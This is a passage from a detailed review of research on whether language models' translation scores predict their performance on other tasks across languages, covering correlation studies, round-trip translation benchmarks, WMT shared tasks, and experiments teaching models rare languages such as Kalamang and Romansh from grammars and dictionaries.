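| HellaSwag | choose a sensible continuation | 30 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| AfriMMLU | answer exam questions, mostly in African languages | 17 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| AfriXNLI | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 17 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
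| Global MMLU | answer exam questions | 14 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| MGSM | solve school maths problems | 10 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| MLQA | find the answer in a passage | 6 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Translation scores account for 86% of the variation between languages when *r* is 0.93, but only 38% when *r* is 0.62. Issaka and colleagues suggest that translation measures how well a model can understand and express meaning in a language. If so, translation scores would predict performance better on tasks that mainly need comprehension than on tasks that also need regional knowledge or arithmetic. They therefore recommend following a translation test with direct tests of the abilities a particular use requires.

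### Testing the correlations

The result for Belebele is the most convincing because it covers 115 languages. Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, so a model might translate an English text into Hausa, for example, in one test and read the Hausa version of the same text in the other. If the FLORES texts were in its training data, both scores could rise. But this overlap can't be the main explanation for the correlation, because xCOMET and Belebele scores still had a correlation of 0.91 when the translation scores came from NTREX-128, which uses different texts and shares 85 languages with Belebele.

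Even a correlation this strong can hide large differences at the bottom of the scale. These are some of Phi-4's scores on FLORES-200 and Belebele. MetricX is reversed here so that higher is better on every measure. Random guessing on Belebele would score 25%.

| Language | xCOMET | MetricX | Belebele, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.85 | 19.6 | 85 |
| Bengali | 0.51 | 19.2 | 68 |
| Assamese | 0.32 | 16.7 | 53 |
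| Cebuano | 0.23 | 11.0 | 57 |
| Central Kurdish | 0.22 | 8.4 | 44 |
| Bambara | 0.23 | 5.9 | 32 |
| Amharic | 0.22 | 3.3 | 29 |

Phi-4 is equally bad at translating into the last four languages, according to xCOMET. Yet it answered more than half the questions correctly in Cebuano, a major language of the Philippines, and was close to guessing in Amharic. MetricX puts the four languages in the right order. The xCOMET score for Cebuano seems to be wrong, because its chrF++ score was 40.8, about the same as for Bengali. Anyone who used xCOMET alone to screen languages could have wrongly ruled out Cebuano.

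Some of the other correlations rest on very few languages. AfriMMLU and AfriXNLI share only three languages with WMT24++, and all 14 correlations for those combinations are between 0.91 and 1.00. With only three points, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would give an *r* above 0.95 by chance about one time in ten. Leaving out these combinations lowers the median correlation only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.90 for xCOMET and from 0.89 to 0.87 for MetricX.

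The correlation of 0.76 for MLQA covers only six languages, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.97. A bigger problem is that Phi-4 failed the test in every language, with all six scores between 0 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. We can learn almost nothing about question answering by correlating translation quality with such tiny differences.

Something similar happened with MGSM, where Phi-4 solved 39% of the maths problems in Spanish but only 2% in Russian and 6% in Chinese. Yet it answered 88% of the Belebele reading questions in Russian and 90% in Chinese, and it is hard to believe that a model can read both languages that well but do almost no school maths in them. The low scores may come from the test format, which required a final answer without written reasoning and gave credit only for an exact match. If so, the weaker correlation with MGSM isn't good evidence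 that translation quality fails to predict mathematical ability.

AfriMMLU had the highest median correlation, 0.92, but mainly because Phi-4 did much better in French and Swahili than in the other 15 languages, such as Wolof and Luganda. It answered 65% of the questions correctly in French and 44% in Swahili, but between 29% and 39% in the others, where guessing would get 25%. Among the languages that Issaka and colleagues class as low-resource, the median correlation was −0.08 for AfriMMLU and −0.15 for AfriXNLI. It was 0.86 for Belebele, where Phi-4's scores in such languages vary much more. A translation score can therefore help to find low-resource languages that a model understands moderately well, but it can't rank languages in which the model can hardly do the task.

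HellaSwag has a different weakness, which is that its questions, like those of TruthfulQA, were machine-translated from English. Where the machine translation is bad, a model may choose the wrong answer because the question makes no sense. Translation quality and HellaSwag scores would then rise together across languages even if Phi-4 understood all of them equally well. INCLUDE, whose questions were written in each language, had the weakest median correlation, but its questions also cover different subjects in different languages, which adds noise and probably weakens the correlation.

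Phi-4 may also make the relationship look stronger than it usually is. Issaka and colleagues call it representative, but they also describe it as unusual because it had strong correlations on benchmarks where other models did not. Llama 3.3 70B and the Qwen3 models had broadly similar patterns, except that most or all of their correlations with MGSM were too weak to be statistically significant. The relationship nearly disappeared in the smallest Gemma 3 model and was erratic in the largest, Gemma 3 27B, where SSA-COMET and MGSM had a correlation of −0.74. Gemma 3 27B is a good translator for an open-weight model of its size, so weak or erratic correlations are not limited to models that translate badly.

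Issaka and colleagues measured only translation out of English, while most of the benchmarks test reading. If Bafna and colleagues are right, translation into English should predict scores on those benchmarks better. The amount of training text in each language could also explain the correlation, by affecting both translation quality and benchmark scores.

### Round trips through four languages

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the multilingual tests developers usually report mostly measure mathematics and factual recall. They propose round-trip translation instead, in which a model translates an English text into another language and back, and a judge compares the result with the original. This requires no reference translation, and because the judge compares two English texts, it doesn't need to be proficient in languages such as Quechua or Amharic.

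Their benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT), uses a longer round trip, in which a model translates each of 200 English texts through four languages in turn and then back into English. Each text goes through eight different chains of languages, giving 1,600 test items. One fifth of the texts are academic abstracts and one fifth are informal, with slang and idioms. The rest are short passages that test things like implied meaning, politeness and the links between sentences.

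The judge, the language model Grok 4.1 Fast, marks errors and deducts the default MQM penalties from 100. A text passes if it scores at least 80, so one critical error, which deducts 25 points, fails it. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed. Gemini-3-Flash is the only closed model in the study.

| Chain | Resource level | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemma-4-31B Instruct | Qwen3.5-397B Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
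|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | high | 95.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | high | 98.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | high | 98.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 71.5 |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | medium | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | medium | 95.5 | 90.0 | 77.0 | 46.5 |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | medium | 95.5 | 61.5 | 87.0 | 51.5 |
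| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | low | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | low | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

Gemini averaged 97.0 on the high-resource chains and 59.2 on the low-resource ones. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, fell from 89.0 to 32.0, and DeepSeek fell from 81.3 to 1.0. The three models are fairly close in major languages but very far apart in some of the others, as in the WMT25 results for Icelandic and Estonian. This supports the point that a good score in tested languages is weak evidence about languages with much less training text.

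The size of the drop is partly a result of the test's design, because errors accumulate along a chain. If a model translated 90% of texts successfully at each step, and failures at different steps were independent, only $0.9^5$ = 59% would survive all five, which is almost exactly Gemini's average on the low-resource chains. The pass mark exaggerates the contrast further, because a text that scores 79 fails just as a nonsensical one does. When the judge instead gave each text an overall score out of 100, the drops were still large: Gemini fell from 93.0 to 79.4 and Gemma from 90.4 to 56.1. Gemma and Qwen3.5 are close overall, and their order depends on the scoring method.

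A chain also gives no score for any single language. Gemma passed only 4% of texts on the South American chain, which includes Portuguese, Spanish, Quechua and Guarani. It probably failed on Quechua, Guarani or both, but the result doesn't show which. In the northern European chain, Icelandic is the most likely cause of failure, since it was also one of Gemma 3's worst languages on WMT24++. A developer who wanted to improve the model would need a separate round trip for each language.

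Results also depended on the type of text. Averaged over all 22 model configurations, the pass rate was 61.5% for passages testing basic meaning and 30.8% for informal ones. Gemini scored 80.3 on informal text, while Qwen3.5-397B scored 45.0 despite an overall average of 73.8. Most of that difference would not show up in FLORES scores, because FLORES uses Wikimedia sentences.

### Agreement with user ratings

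To test whether round trips measure something users care about, Skorobogat and colleagues compared them with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. They used three open-weight families, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in a version that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They chose models of roughly the same standard so that size alone would not create a correlation.

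This comparison used simple round trips, from English into one language and back, instead of the eight chains. The languages were Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. The rank correlation between the pass rates and the LMArena ratings was 0.94. For the same six model versions, the correlation with LMArena was −0.09 for MT-AIME24, a set of translated competition maths problems, and −0.26 for INCLUDE.

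Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. If *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two orderings and *n* is the number of models, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A Spearman correlation of 0.943 means that the round trips put the six model versions in the same order as LMArena users did, apart from one swap of neighbours. The swap gives two models a rank difference of 1 and the rest a difference of 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. With six models, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 6 × 35 = 210, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/210 = 0.943.

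Six models can be put in 720 different orders. One matches the users' order exactly and five differ from it by one swap of neighbours, so six of the 720 would do at least as well, which gives the reported *p* value of 0.008. This makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the calculation treats the six versions as unrelated. Two versions of Kimi K2 have much in common, so there is less evidence than six models suggest, perhaps closer to three models' worth. The coefficient is also sensitive to small changes, and could drop to 0.89 if new votes swapped another pair of neighbours.

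The negative correlations are much weaker evidence. About a third of random orderings would give a value of −0.26 or lower, and nearly half would give −0.09 or lower, so these results don't show that better scores on INCLUDE go with worse user ratings. Skorobogat and colleagues say they present the coefficients to show a contrast in direction, not as standalone tests.

Other results support the contrast. Switching on reasoning raised MT-AIME24 scores by more than 20 points without a matching rise in user ratings. The MT-AIME24 ranking agreed closely with the ranking on AIME25, an English maths test (0.94), and the INCLUDE ranking agreed with that on MMLU-Pro, an English knowledge test (0.83). In a review of the mistakes made by Qwen3-235B's reasoning version, every MT-AIME24 error in French, Russian and Thai was a failure of reasoning rather than comprehension, and more than 96% of the INCLUDE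 errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in factual knowledge.

This is good evidence that a higher score on MT-AIME24 need not mean better French. It is less clear that the INCLUDE errors are unrelated to language. A model might know a rule of Bangladeshi law when asked in English but not when asked in Bengali. A reader would class the wrong answer as a factual error, but it would also be a failure of cross-lingual generalisation. Researchers would have to ask the same question in both languages to tell such failures from gaps in the model's knowledge.

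User ratings are also an imperfect standard, because people on LMArena vote on whole answers, so their votes reflect accuracy, tone and layout as well as command of the language. The larger problem is that all seven languages are widely written, and none has the shortage of training data that makes Hausa or Guarani difficult. The correlation of 0.94 supports using round trips to compare similar models in major languages, but it is not direct evidence about the low-resource chains, where LiT's most striking results are.

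### Objections to round-trip translation

Translators and researchers have long distrusted round-trip translation. A poor result doesn't show whether the outward or the return translation went wrong, and a good result can be misleading. Skorobogat and colleagues explain that older statistical systems often copied words they could not translate. A copied English word comes back as perfect English, even though it would have been useless to a reader of the other language.

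Modern models seldom fail like that, but a round trip can still hide their errors. German has a formal and an informal word for "you". If a model addresses a judge with the informal one, the mistake disappears in the translation back because English uses "you" for both. Clumsy wording can also disappear if the model tidies it up on the way back. A model could also write in the wrong language altogether, like the systems at WMT25 that wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. Someone who compared only the original and final English texts would not notice, and the round trip through Swahili might well score better than one through real Maasai. The very low scores on LiT's South American chain suggest that models did not regularly write Spanish instead of Guarani, but a language check on the intermediate texts would show whether they did.

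Skorobogat and colleagues also tested the method on 60 extra texts chosen to be hard to translate there and back, using the same eight chains. The texts contained ambiguous words, idioms, shifts between formal and informal style, physical words used for abstract ideas, and sentences whose structure becomes clear only at the end. On average, 41.3% passed, compared with 52.6% in the main benchmark. Idioms had the lowest pass rate, at 35.3%.

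The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation to the main ranking of 0.95 overall, ranging from 0.78 for the informal texts to 0.96 for basic meaning. The researchers read some of the translations and found that stronger models often kept awkward wording through to the end instead of fixing it, because they were prompted to translate faithfully.

That last observation answers part of the objection, because it means many errors survive the return trip. The stable ranking is less reassuring. Both sets of texts went through the same chains to the same judge, so a round trip would hide the same kinds of error in both. The 22 model configurations also ranged from an average of about 5% to 87% on the main benchmark, and almost any two reasonable tests would rank models that far apart in the same order. A better test would be to have people who read Hausa or Tamil score the intermediate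 translations and compare their scores with the round-trip results.

The scoring method matters less. Skorobogat and colleagues got much the same ranking with pass rates, average MQM scores and the judge's overall scores. Gemini came first on all three, and most models in the middle moved by only one or two places.

### Strong languages and strong models

Issaka and colleagues found that Phi-4 scored higher on INCLUDE in languages it translated well. Skorobogat and colleagues found that models with higher INCLUDE scores did not get better user ratings, while models that were better at round-trip translation did. Both findings can be true, though they seem to conflict, because the first compares languages within one model and the second compares different models.

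An invented example shows how independent those questions are. Two models take a translation test and an exam in three languages.

| Model and test | French | Hausa | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, translation | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| Model A, exam | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Model B, translation | 85 | 65 | 45 |
| Model B, exam | 80 | 65 | 50 |

Within each model, translation and exam scores have a correlation of 1 across the three languages. But in every language, Model A has a higher translation score than Model B and a lower exam score, so anyone who chose between them by translation score would choose the worse model for exams. This could easily happen with real models if A were a translation specialist like TranslateGemma and B were a larger general-purpose model.

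Translation scores could rank models correctly within every language and still be useless for comparing languages. For instance, a metric might be stricter in Finnish than in Hindi. If it lowered every model's Finnish score by the same amount, the models would stay in the right order, but Finnish would look like a weak language for all of them.

The results of Issaka and colleagues can help someone who already uses Phi-4 and wants to know whether it will work better in Bengali or Bambara. The results of Skorobogat and colleagues offer some help in choosing between Kimi and DeepSeek for German-speaking users. Neither study helps much in choosing between two models for use in Hausa. That would require comparing many similar models on translation and other tasks within the same low-resource language. Issaka and colleagues had some of the necessary data, but their models differed so much in size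 that the correlation would mostly reflect size.

### The same models on several tasks

Another approach is to give the same models translation and other tasks in many languages and compare the results. WMT did this in 2025. Kocmi, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, report that results varied substantially between tasks and between languages. Reasoning and writing across languages remained difficult, and it was still hard to judge the results reliably.

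The 20 models in the test included many of those in that year's translation contest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and TowerPlus. They translated the WMT25 texts and did four other kinds of task in smaller sets of languages.

- For open-ended writing, Kocmi and colleagues prepared 100 requests, such as a news report on a new shopping centre, and adapted them to 20 combinations of language, script and country. Native speakers then corrected the wording. Nearly half of the requests mention a particular language or country.
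- For summarising, models read product or restaurant reviews in several languages and summarised them in one of 14. In 86% of cases, none of the reviews was in the language of the summary.
- For reasoning, they solved puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, such as working out how to say "the male impalas' horns" in Hadza, a language of Tanzania, from a few translated phrases. Each puzzle appeared in up to 15 languages.
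- For judging, they scored other models' translations, summaries and open-ended writing, and the organisers compared the scores with those of human annotators.

In translation, the source text supplies the content, the order of ideas and often much of the sentence structure. A model that writes a news report in Icelandic has to produce all of that itself, so open-ended writing tests abilities that translation largely leaves out. The organisers included this task because models that sound natural in English can sound robotic in other languages, or use English turns of phrase.

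The puzzles are useful for testing whether the language of the instructions affects a model's performance. Hardly any model will have learned Hadza, and each puzzle takes the same reasoning whether the instructions are in English or Estonian. If a model solves a puzzle in English but fails it in Estonian, the language of the instructions is a likely cause. Most multilingual exams can't isolate that effect as well, because they also depend on facts that a model may have seen in only one language.

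The variation between tasks is evidence against treating one translation ranking as a ranking of general multilingual ability, but it does not show how much the abilities differ. The tasks covered different languages and used different scoring methods, and unreliable scores can make related abilities look unrelated. Strong agreement between the task rankings would also be hard to interpret, because the models ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters.

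WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) tested systems on answering questions about a document in the same language, summarising a document in the same or another language, and responding to open-ended requests. Each system was limited to 10 billion parameters across all its models, which removes much of the confounding effect of model size. The 24 test languages included Yoruba, Haitian Creole, Central Kurdish and Bhojpuri. Some of these are the kind of language missing from the 2026 human evaluations of translation. But translation was left to separate contests and the models were not tested on it here, so the results cannot show whether models that translate well also do well at the other tasks.

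BenchMAX, a 2025 benchmark suite, compares languages more evenly by giving models the same material in 17 languages. It tests translation alongside instruction following, reasoning, programming, long documents and the use of software tools. BenchMAX found that the gaps between languages depended on the ability tested, and that increasing model size alone did not close them. The 17 languages all have plenty of written text and are too few to support many conclusions about rare ones, but the finding is a reason not to use any one task, including translation, to represent the rest.

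### Safety behaviour in other languages

Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime, and much of that training is in English. Whether the refusals carry over to other languages is also a question of cross-lingual generalisation. In 2025 and 2026, government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested models in a range of languages. They found that safeguards often carried over but tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, by an amount that depended on the language and the type of request. They also found that automatic judges made enough mistakes in some languages that people needed to check their results.

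A translation score is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse harmful requests in other languages. A model can understand a harmful request in Swahili and still fail to apply what it learned in English about refusing. Better command of a language could even increase the danger, since a harmful answer is more useful in fluent Swahili than in broken Swahili. Safety testers therefore need to examine the model's answers in each language directly, even when its translation score is high.

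## Experiments with languages the model has hardly seen

A model's high score on translation into Swedish is weak evidence that ability spreads from one language to another, because the model has trained on a great deal of Swedish. Languages almost absent from the training data are a better test. To translate them well, a model has to draw on related languages it knows or on material in the prompt, such as a dictionary. Only drawing on related languages is cross-lingual generalisation in the usual sense. A model that relies on a dictionary may be good at using reference material without knowing much of the language.

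### A grammar book for Kalamang

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a Papuan language of Indonesia, and very little text in it exists online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a 500-page grammar, a word list and about 400 sentences with English translations. The models translated 50 short sentences in each direction between Kalamang and English, with different parts of this material in the prompt.

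For comparison, Tanzer learned to translate Kalamang from the same material. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated over several weeks, consulting the sentence pairs and the internet. Tanzer's chrF scores were 57.0 into Kalamang and 51.6 into English, and the best model scores were 45.8 and 44.7.

Later models can process far more text at once. The table gives their chrF scores for translating from English into Kalamang. The first six rows come from *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on the model in the sixth row, and the last two come from Meta's product page for *Llama 4*.

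| Model | No material | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not reported | 42.2 | 39.7 |

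Half the book, together with the example sentences, raised scores by 32 to 46 points. Adding the other half raised the scores of three models, left MiniMax's unchanged and slightly lowered those of the remaining three. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched Tanzer's score when translating into Kalamang. When translating from Kalamang, Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.7 with the whole book, about 5 points below Tanzer. Matching someone who has studied a language for a few weeks is also a much lower standard than matching a native speaker.

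Kalamang is becoming a less reliable test as models train on more of the web, because the grammar is free to download. MiniMax's developers suspect that their rivals' training data contained Kalamang, since the rivals scored higher when the prompt contained no material on the language. Copied names and lucky guesses from Indonesian could also explain a score of 10 or 20. *SIEVE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, prints no examples from it to avoid leaking them into future training data.

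Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even on the same benchmark. *SIEVE* uses a version of the book with about 50,000 tokens, while MiniMax's prompts have about 81,000 tokens for half the book and 133,000 for the whole book. *Cartridges* (2025) tests only translation into English.

### Explanations and example sentences

The original experiment did not show which part of the grammar book helped. In the Kalamang sentence for "the dog ate the fish", *bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish", and the ending *-at* on *sor* marks the fish as the thing eaten. A grammar can explain this ending in a paragraph, but a reader could also work it out from a few translated sentences.

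*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated examples. It combined the two sets of 50 test sentences and scored the translations with chrF++. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small closed model.

| Material in the prompt | Length in words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
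|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| examples with word-by-word glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| five examples for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English. For translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers tidied the examples and added glosses, which give the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. The most effective prompt for translating into Kalamang was also the shortest. It used examples chosen to match the words of each sentence.

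Aycock and colleagues attribute most of the differences to vocabulary. They counted how many of the test's distinct words appeared in each prompt, and this count predicted the scores well in both directions. The explanations also mention Kalamang words, which may be why they led to better scores than an empty prompt.

The researchers repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani, which the model had probably seen a little of in training. Giving the model a Guarani grammar lowered its score for English to Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while giving it only the grammar's example sentences lowered the score to 25.8. The Nepali scores hardly changed.

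After training on the book's sentence pairs, a much smaller model, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse into English, at 28.6. A model can therefore get a moderate score on this benchmark without being able to reason from a grammar.

But the model could use grammatical information for other tasks. Aycock and colleagues had Gemini choose between real Kalamang sentences and copies with the words in the wrong order. Adding a summary of the language's features to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3 percentage points. The same summary helped translation only inconsistently.

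Later researchers mostly agree that vocabulary and examples matter more than rules. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China, and found that dictionaries helped but grammar did not noticeably help. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) were more positive about grammatical descriptions in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*. Their models learned constructed languages to some extent from such descriptions and did much better after training on worked-out reasoning, but still had difficulty with complex constructions.

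The form of the information may also matter. In *GrammaMT* (2024), adding glosses to the example sentences raised the chrF++ score for Gitksan, an Indigenous language of western Canada, only from 25.1 to 25.8. Glossing the sentence to be translated raised it to 47.7. But such a gloss includes word meanings, so grammar probably accounts for only part of the gain.

Aycock and colleagues' results are good evidence that explanations added little for a small model from 2024 on short, easy sentences. A stronger model might make better use of them, especially in long sentences where word order and endings decide the meaning.

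### Training models to use a dictionary

Developers can also train a model to make better use of reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models on four varieties of Romansh and seven other rare languages. Every prompt contained dictionary entries and a few translated sentences, and most also had passages from a grammar book.

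The researchers compared two ways of training. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the reference translation. In reinforcement learning, it writes several translations of each sentence, a program scores them with chrF, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They then tested the models on two Romansh varieties and five unrelated languages that were not used in this training: Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. The table gives chrF scores for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

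| Version | New Romansh varieties to German, with material | English to five unrelated languages, with material | English to the same five, without material |
|---|---|---|---|
| before this training | 32.0 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| supervised | 54.6 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 26.8 | 11.9 |

Supervised training gave the best results in the new Romansh varieties but the worst in the unrelated languages when the prompt contained reference material. This is direct evidence against the language claim, because ranking the two trained models by their Romansh results would put them in the wrong order for Wolof. The supervised model did worse with the dictionary and examples than without them. Its score for Kachin was 1.3, far below what unrelated text in the same alphabet would normally get, so it may not have returned a proper answer.

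Reinforcement learning improved translation for the unrelated languages only when the material was in the prompt. The model had learned a skill that carried over to other language families, but it had not learned Wolof or Kachin. Its average of 26.8 is still low. Guarani and Wolof have their own Wikipedia editions, so the original Qwen model may have seen some text in both.

Without reference material, the models could write fluent English unrelated to the source. Given a Kalamang sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that Rustam "sees and hears the sound". With the material, it wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", but a reader who knew only English could not tell that this translation was more accurate.

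To find out which material mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested separate models with one component missing.

| Material in training and test | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| dictionary, examples and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| no grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| no examples | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| no dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| none | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Grammar again contributed least, even though the training rewarded any use of it that improved the translation. But the model was small and was given only two passages of grammar at a time. Another comparison suggests that models can use reference material without being trained to do so. A model trained without the material but tested with it scored 28 when translating into Kalamang, while one trained with it but tested without it scored 17.

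Teams at the 2026 WMT conference combined language models with other resources. The programme on Machine Translate includes Grammatist, a system of agents that supplies explicit linguistic knowledge, and a study of Ainu, an Indigenous language of northern Japan, in which a general-purpose model works with a dedicated translation system and a dictionary. For Northern Sámi, one developer adapted existing dictionaries and translation rules, without using any language model's knowledge of the language. Rankings of such systems therefore partly reflect the dictionaries they use.

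### Which languages models translate best

Without reference material, a model has to rely on its training data, including text in related languages. In *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs If English Was Not the Central Language?*, Diandaru, Susanto and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2, whose developers published a list of its main training languages. They had the model translate FLORES-200 sentences from English into 26 languages on the list and 15 others, using a one-shot prompt.

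The seven-billion-parameter model scored above 10 BLEU in all 26 listed languages, from 11.1 in Korean to 43.2 in Portuguese. It reached 10 in only four of the 15 unlisted languages. Grouping the unlisted languages by their closest relatives on the list makes the pattern clearer.

| Closest relative on the list | Script | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| very close (such as Dutch for Afrikaans) | Latin or Cyrillic | Afrikaans 23.5, Galician 16.6, Macedonian 11.9, Slovak 11.8 |
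| more distant (such as Indonesian for Javanese) | Latin | Tagalog 9.7, Javanese 4.3, Icelandic 2.4 |
| none close | Latin | Welsh 1.8, Basque 0.9, Igbo 0.4 |
| none close | other | Georgian 3.0, Armenian 1.6, Telugu 0.9, Tamil 0.7, Sinhala 0.3 |

Having a close relative seems to have helped a language much more than having a familiar script. Welsh, Basque and Igbo use the Latin alphabet, yet they scored no better as a group than the five languages with scripts of their own. An unfamiliar script could still matter in other ways, for example by stopping a model from recognising words borrowed from a language it handles well. Each unlisted language may have made up as much as 0.005% of the training data, so some of the Afrikaans score may come from Afrikaans text in that data.

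Increasing the model's size improved translation more for some of these languages than for others. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 raised the score for Tagalog from 9.7 to 16.1 and for Welsh from 1.8 to 5.7, but for Sinhala only from 0.3 to 0.5. Llama 2 is now old, and newer models have much more multilingual training data. Its scores are useful mainly because few developers have since published such a clear list of the languages in their training data.

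An older experiment tested whether training on Czech helps a system translate Upper Sorbian, a related Slavic language of eastern Germany. *CUNI Systems for the Unsupervised and Very Low Resource Translation Task* (2020) reports that a system first trained on German and Czech scored about 10 BLEU points higher than one trained only on the small collection of German and Upper Sorbian translations. The final scores were 57.4 and 56.1 in the two directions. The comparison did not include an unrelated language, so part of the gain may have come from extra training in translating German.

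In *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?* (March 2026), Guo and Sasano tested six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on translating from English into up to 37 languages and back. They estimated how much training text there was in each language from its number of web pages, and measured how far its syntax, such as its word order, differs from English's.

Across languages, round-trip quality correlated more strongly with syntactic distance (−0.60 to −0.72) than with the number of web pages (0.20 to 0.51). Korean, whose syntax is very different from that of English, did worse than its large number of pages would suggest. On MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions, the number of pages was a stronger predictor, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.82. This makes sense if exams depend more on facts a model has read, and it is another reason to doubt that translation and exams measure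 the same ability.

Guo and Sasano also combined the two predictors into one:

$$f(l) = \alpha \cdot 10\,(1 - \text{distance}_l) + (1-\alpha)\,\log_{10}(\text{pages}_l)$$

The combined measure uses the weight α that gave the highest correlation for each model and task. Its correlations with round-trip quality were 0.70 to 0.74, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. It could not have done worse than either predictor alone, because α can be set to 0 or 1. A fair test would apply the chosen weight to new languages.

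These results can be used to estimate how strong a correlation common causes alone could produce between translation and other tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the combined measure had a correlation of 0.74 with round-trip quality and 0.69 with reading comprehension on Belebele. If nothing else connected the two tasks, their correlation would still be roughly 0.74 × 0.69 = 0.51.

Each of the 37 languages has more than 0.1% of the pages in the web collection, so this formula may not work for languages with almost no text, such as Kalamang or Ladin. For these languages, having a close relative or a usable dictionary could matter more than small differences in the number of pages.

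### Translating into and out of a rare language

Models usually translate out of a rare language better than into it. With no reference material, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 41.3 chrF++ from Guarani to English and 26.6 in the reverse direction, and 65.2 and 42.5 for Nepali. But the metric may be stricter in Guarani and Nepali than in English.

Experiments on Romansh avoid this problem by comparing two systems in both translation directions. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 model on real Romansh text paired with German translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on some human translations. The BLEU scores are averages over six varieties of Romansh.

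| System | German to Romansh | Romansh to German |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.2 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.9 | 53.7 |
| NLLB-200 trained on Romansh | 44.1 | 48.5 |

The trained model's scores in the two directions differ by only 4.4 points, compared with 20.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, so most of Gemini's gap is a real weakness in writing Romansh and not an effect of the metric. Gemini is better than the trained model at translating from Romansh but much worse at translating into it, which is strong evidence against the direction claim. Averaging the two directions would hide this difference, giving 43.3 for Gemini and 46.3 for the trained model.

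Sixteen native speakers rated the fluency and accuracy of translations into Romansh and reached the same conclusion. The researchers rescaled the ratings so that each person's average was 0. For fluency, human translations scored 0.47, the trained model 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro −0.82.

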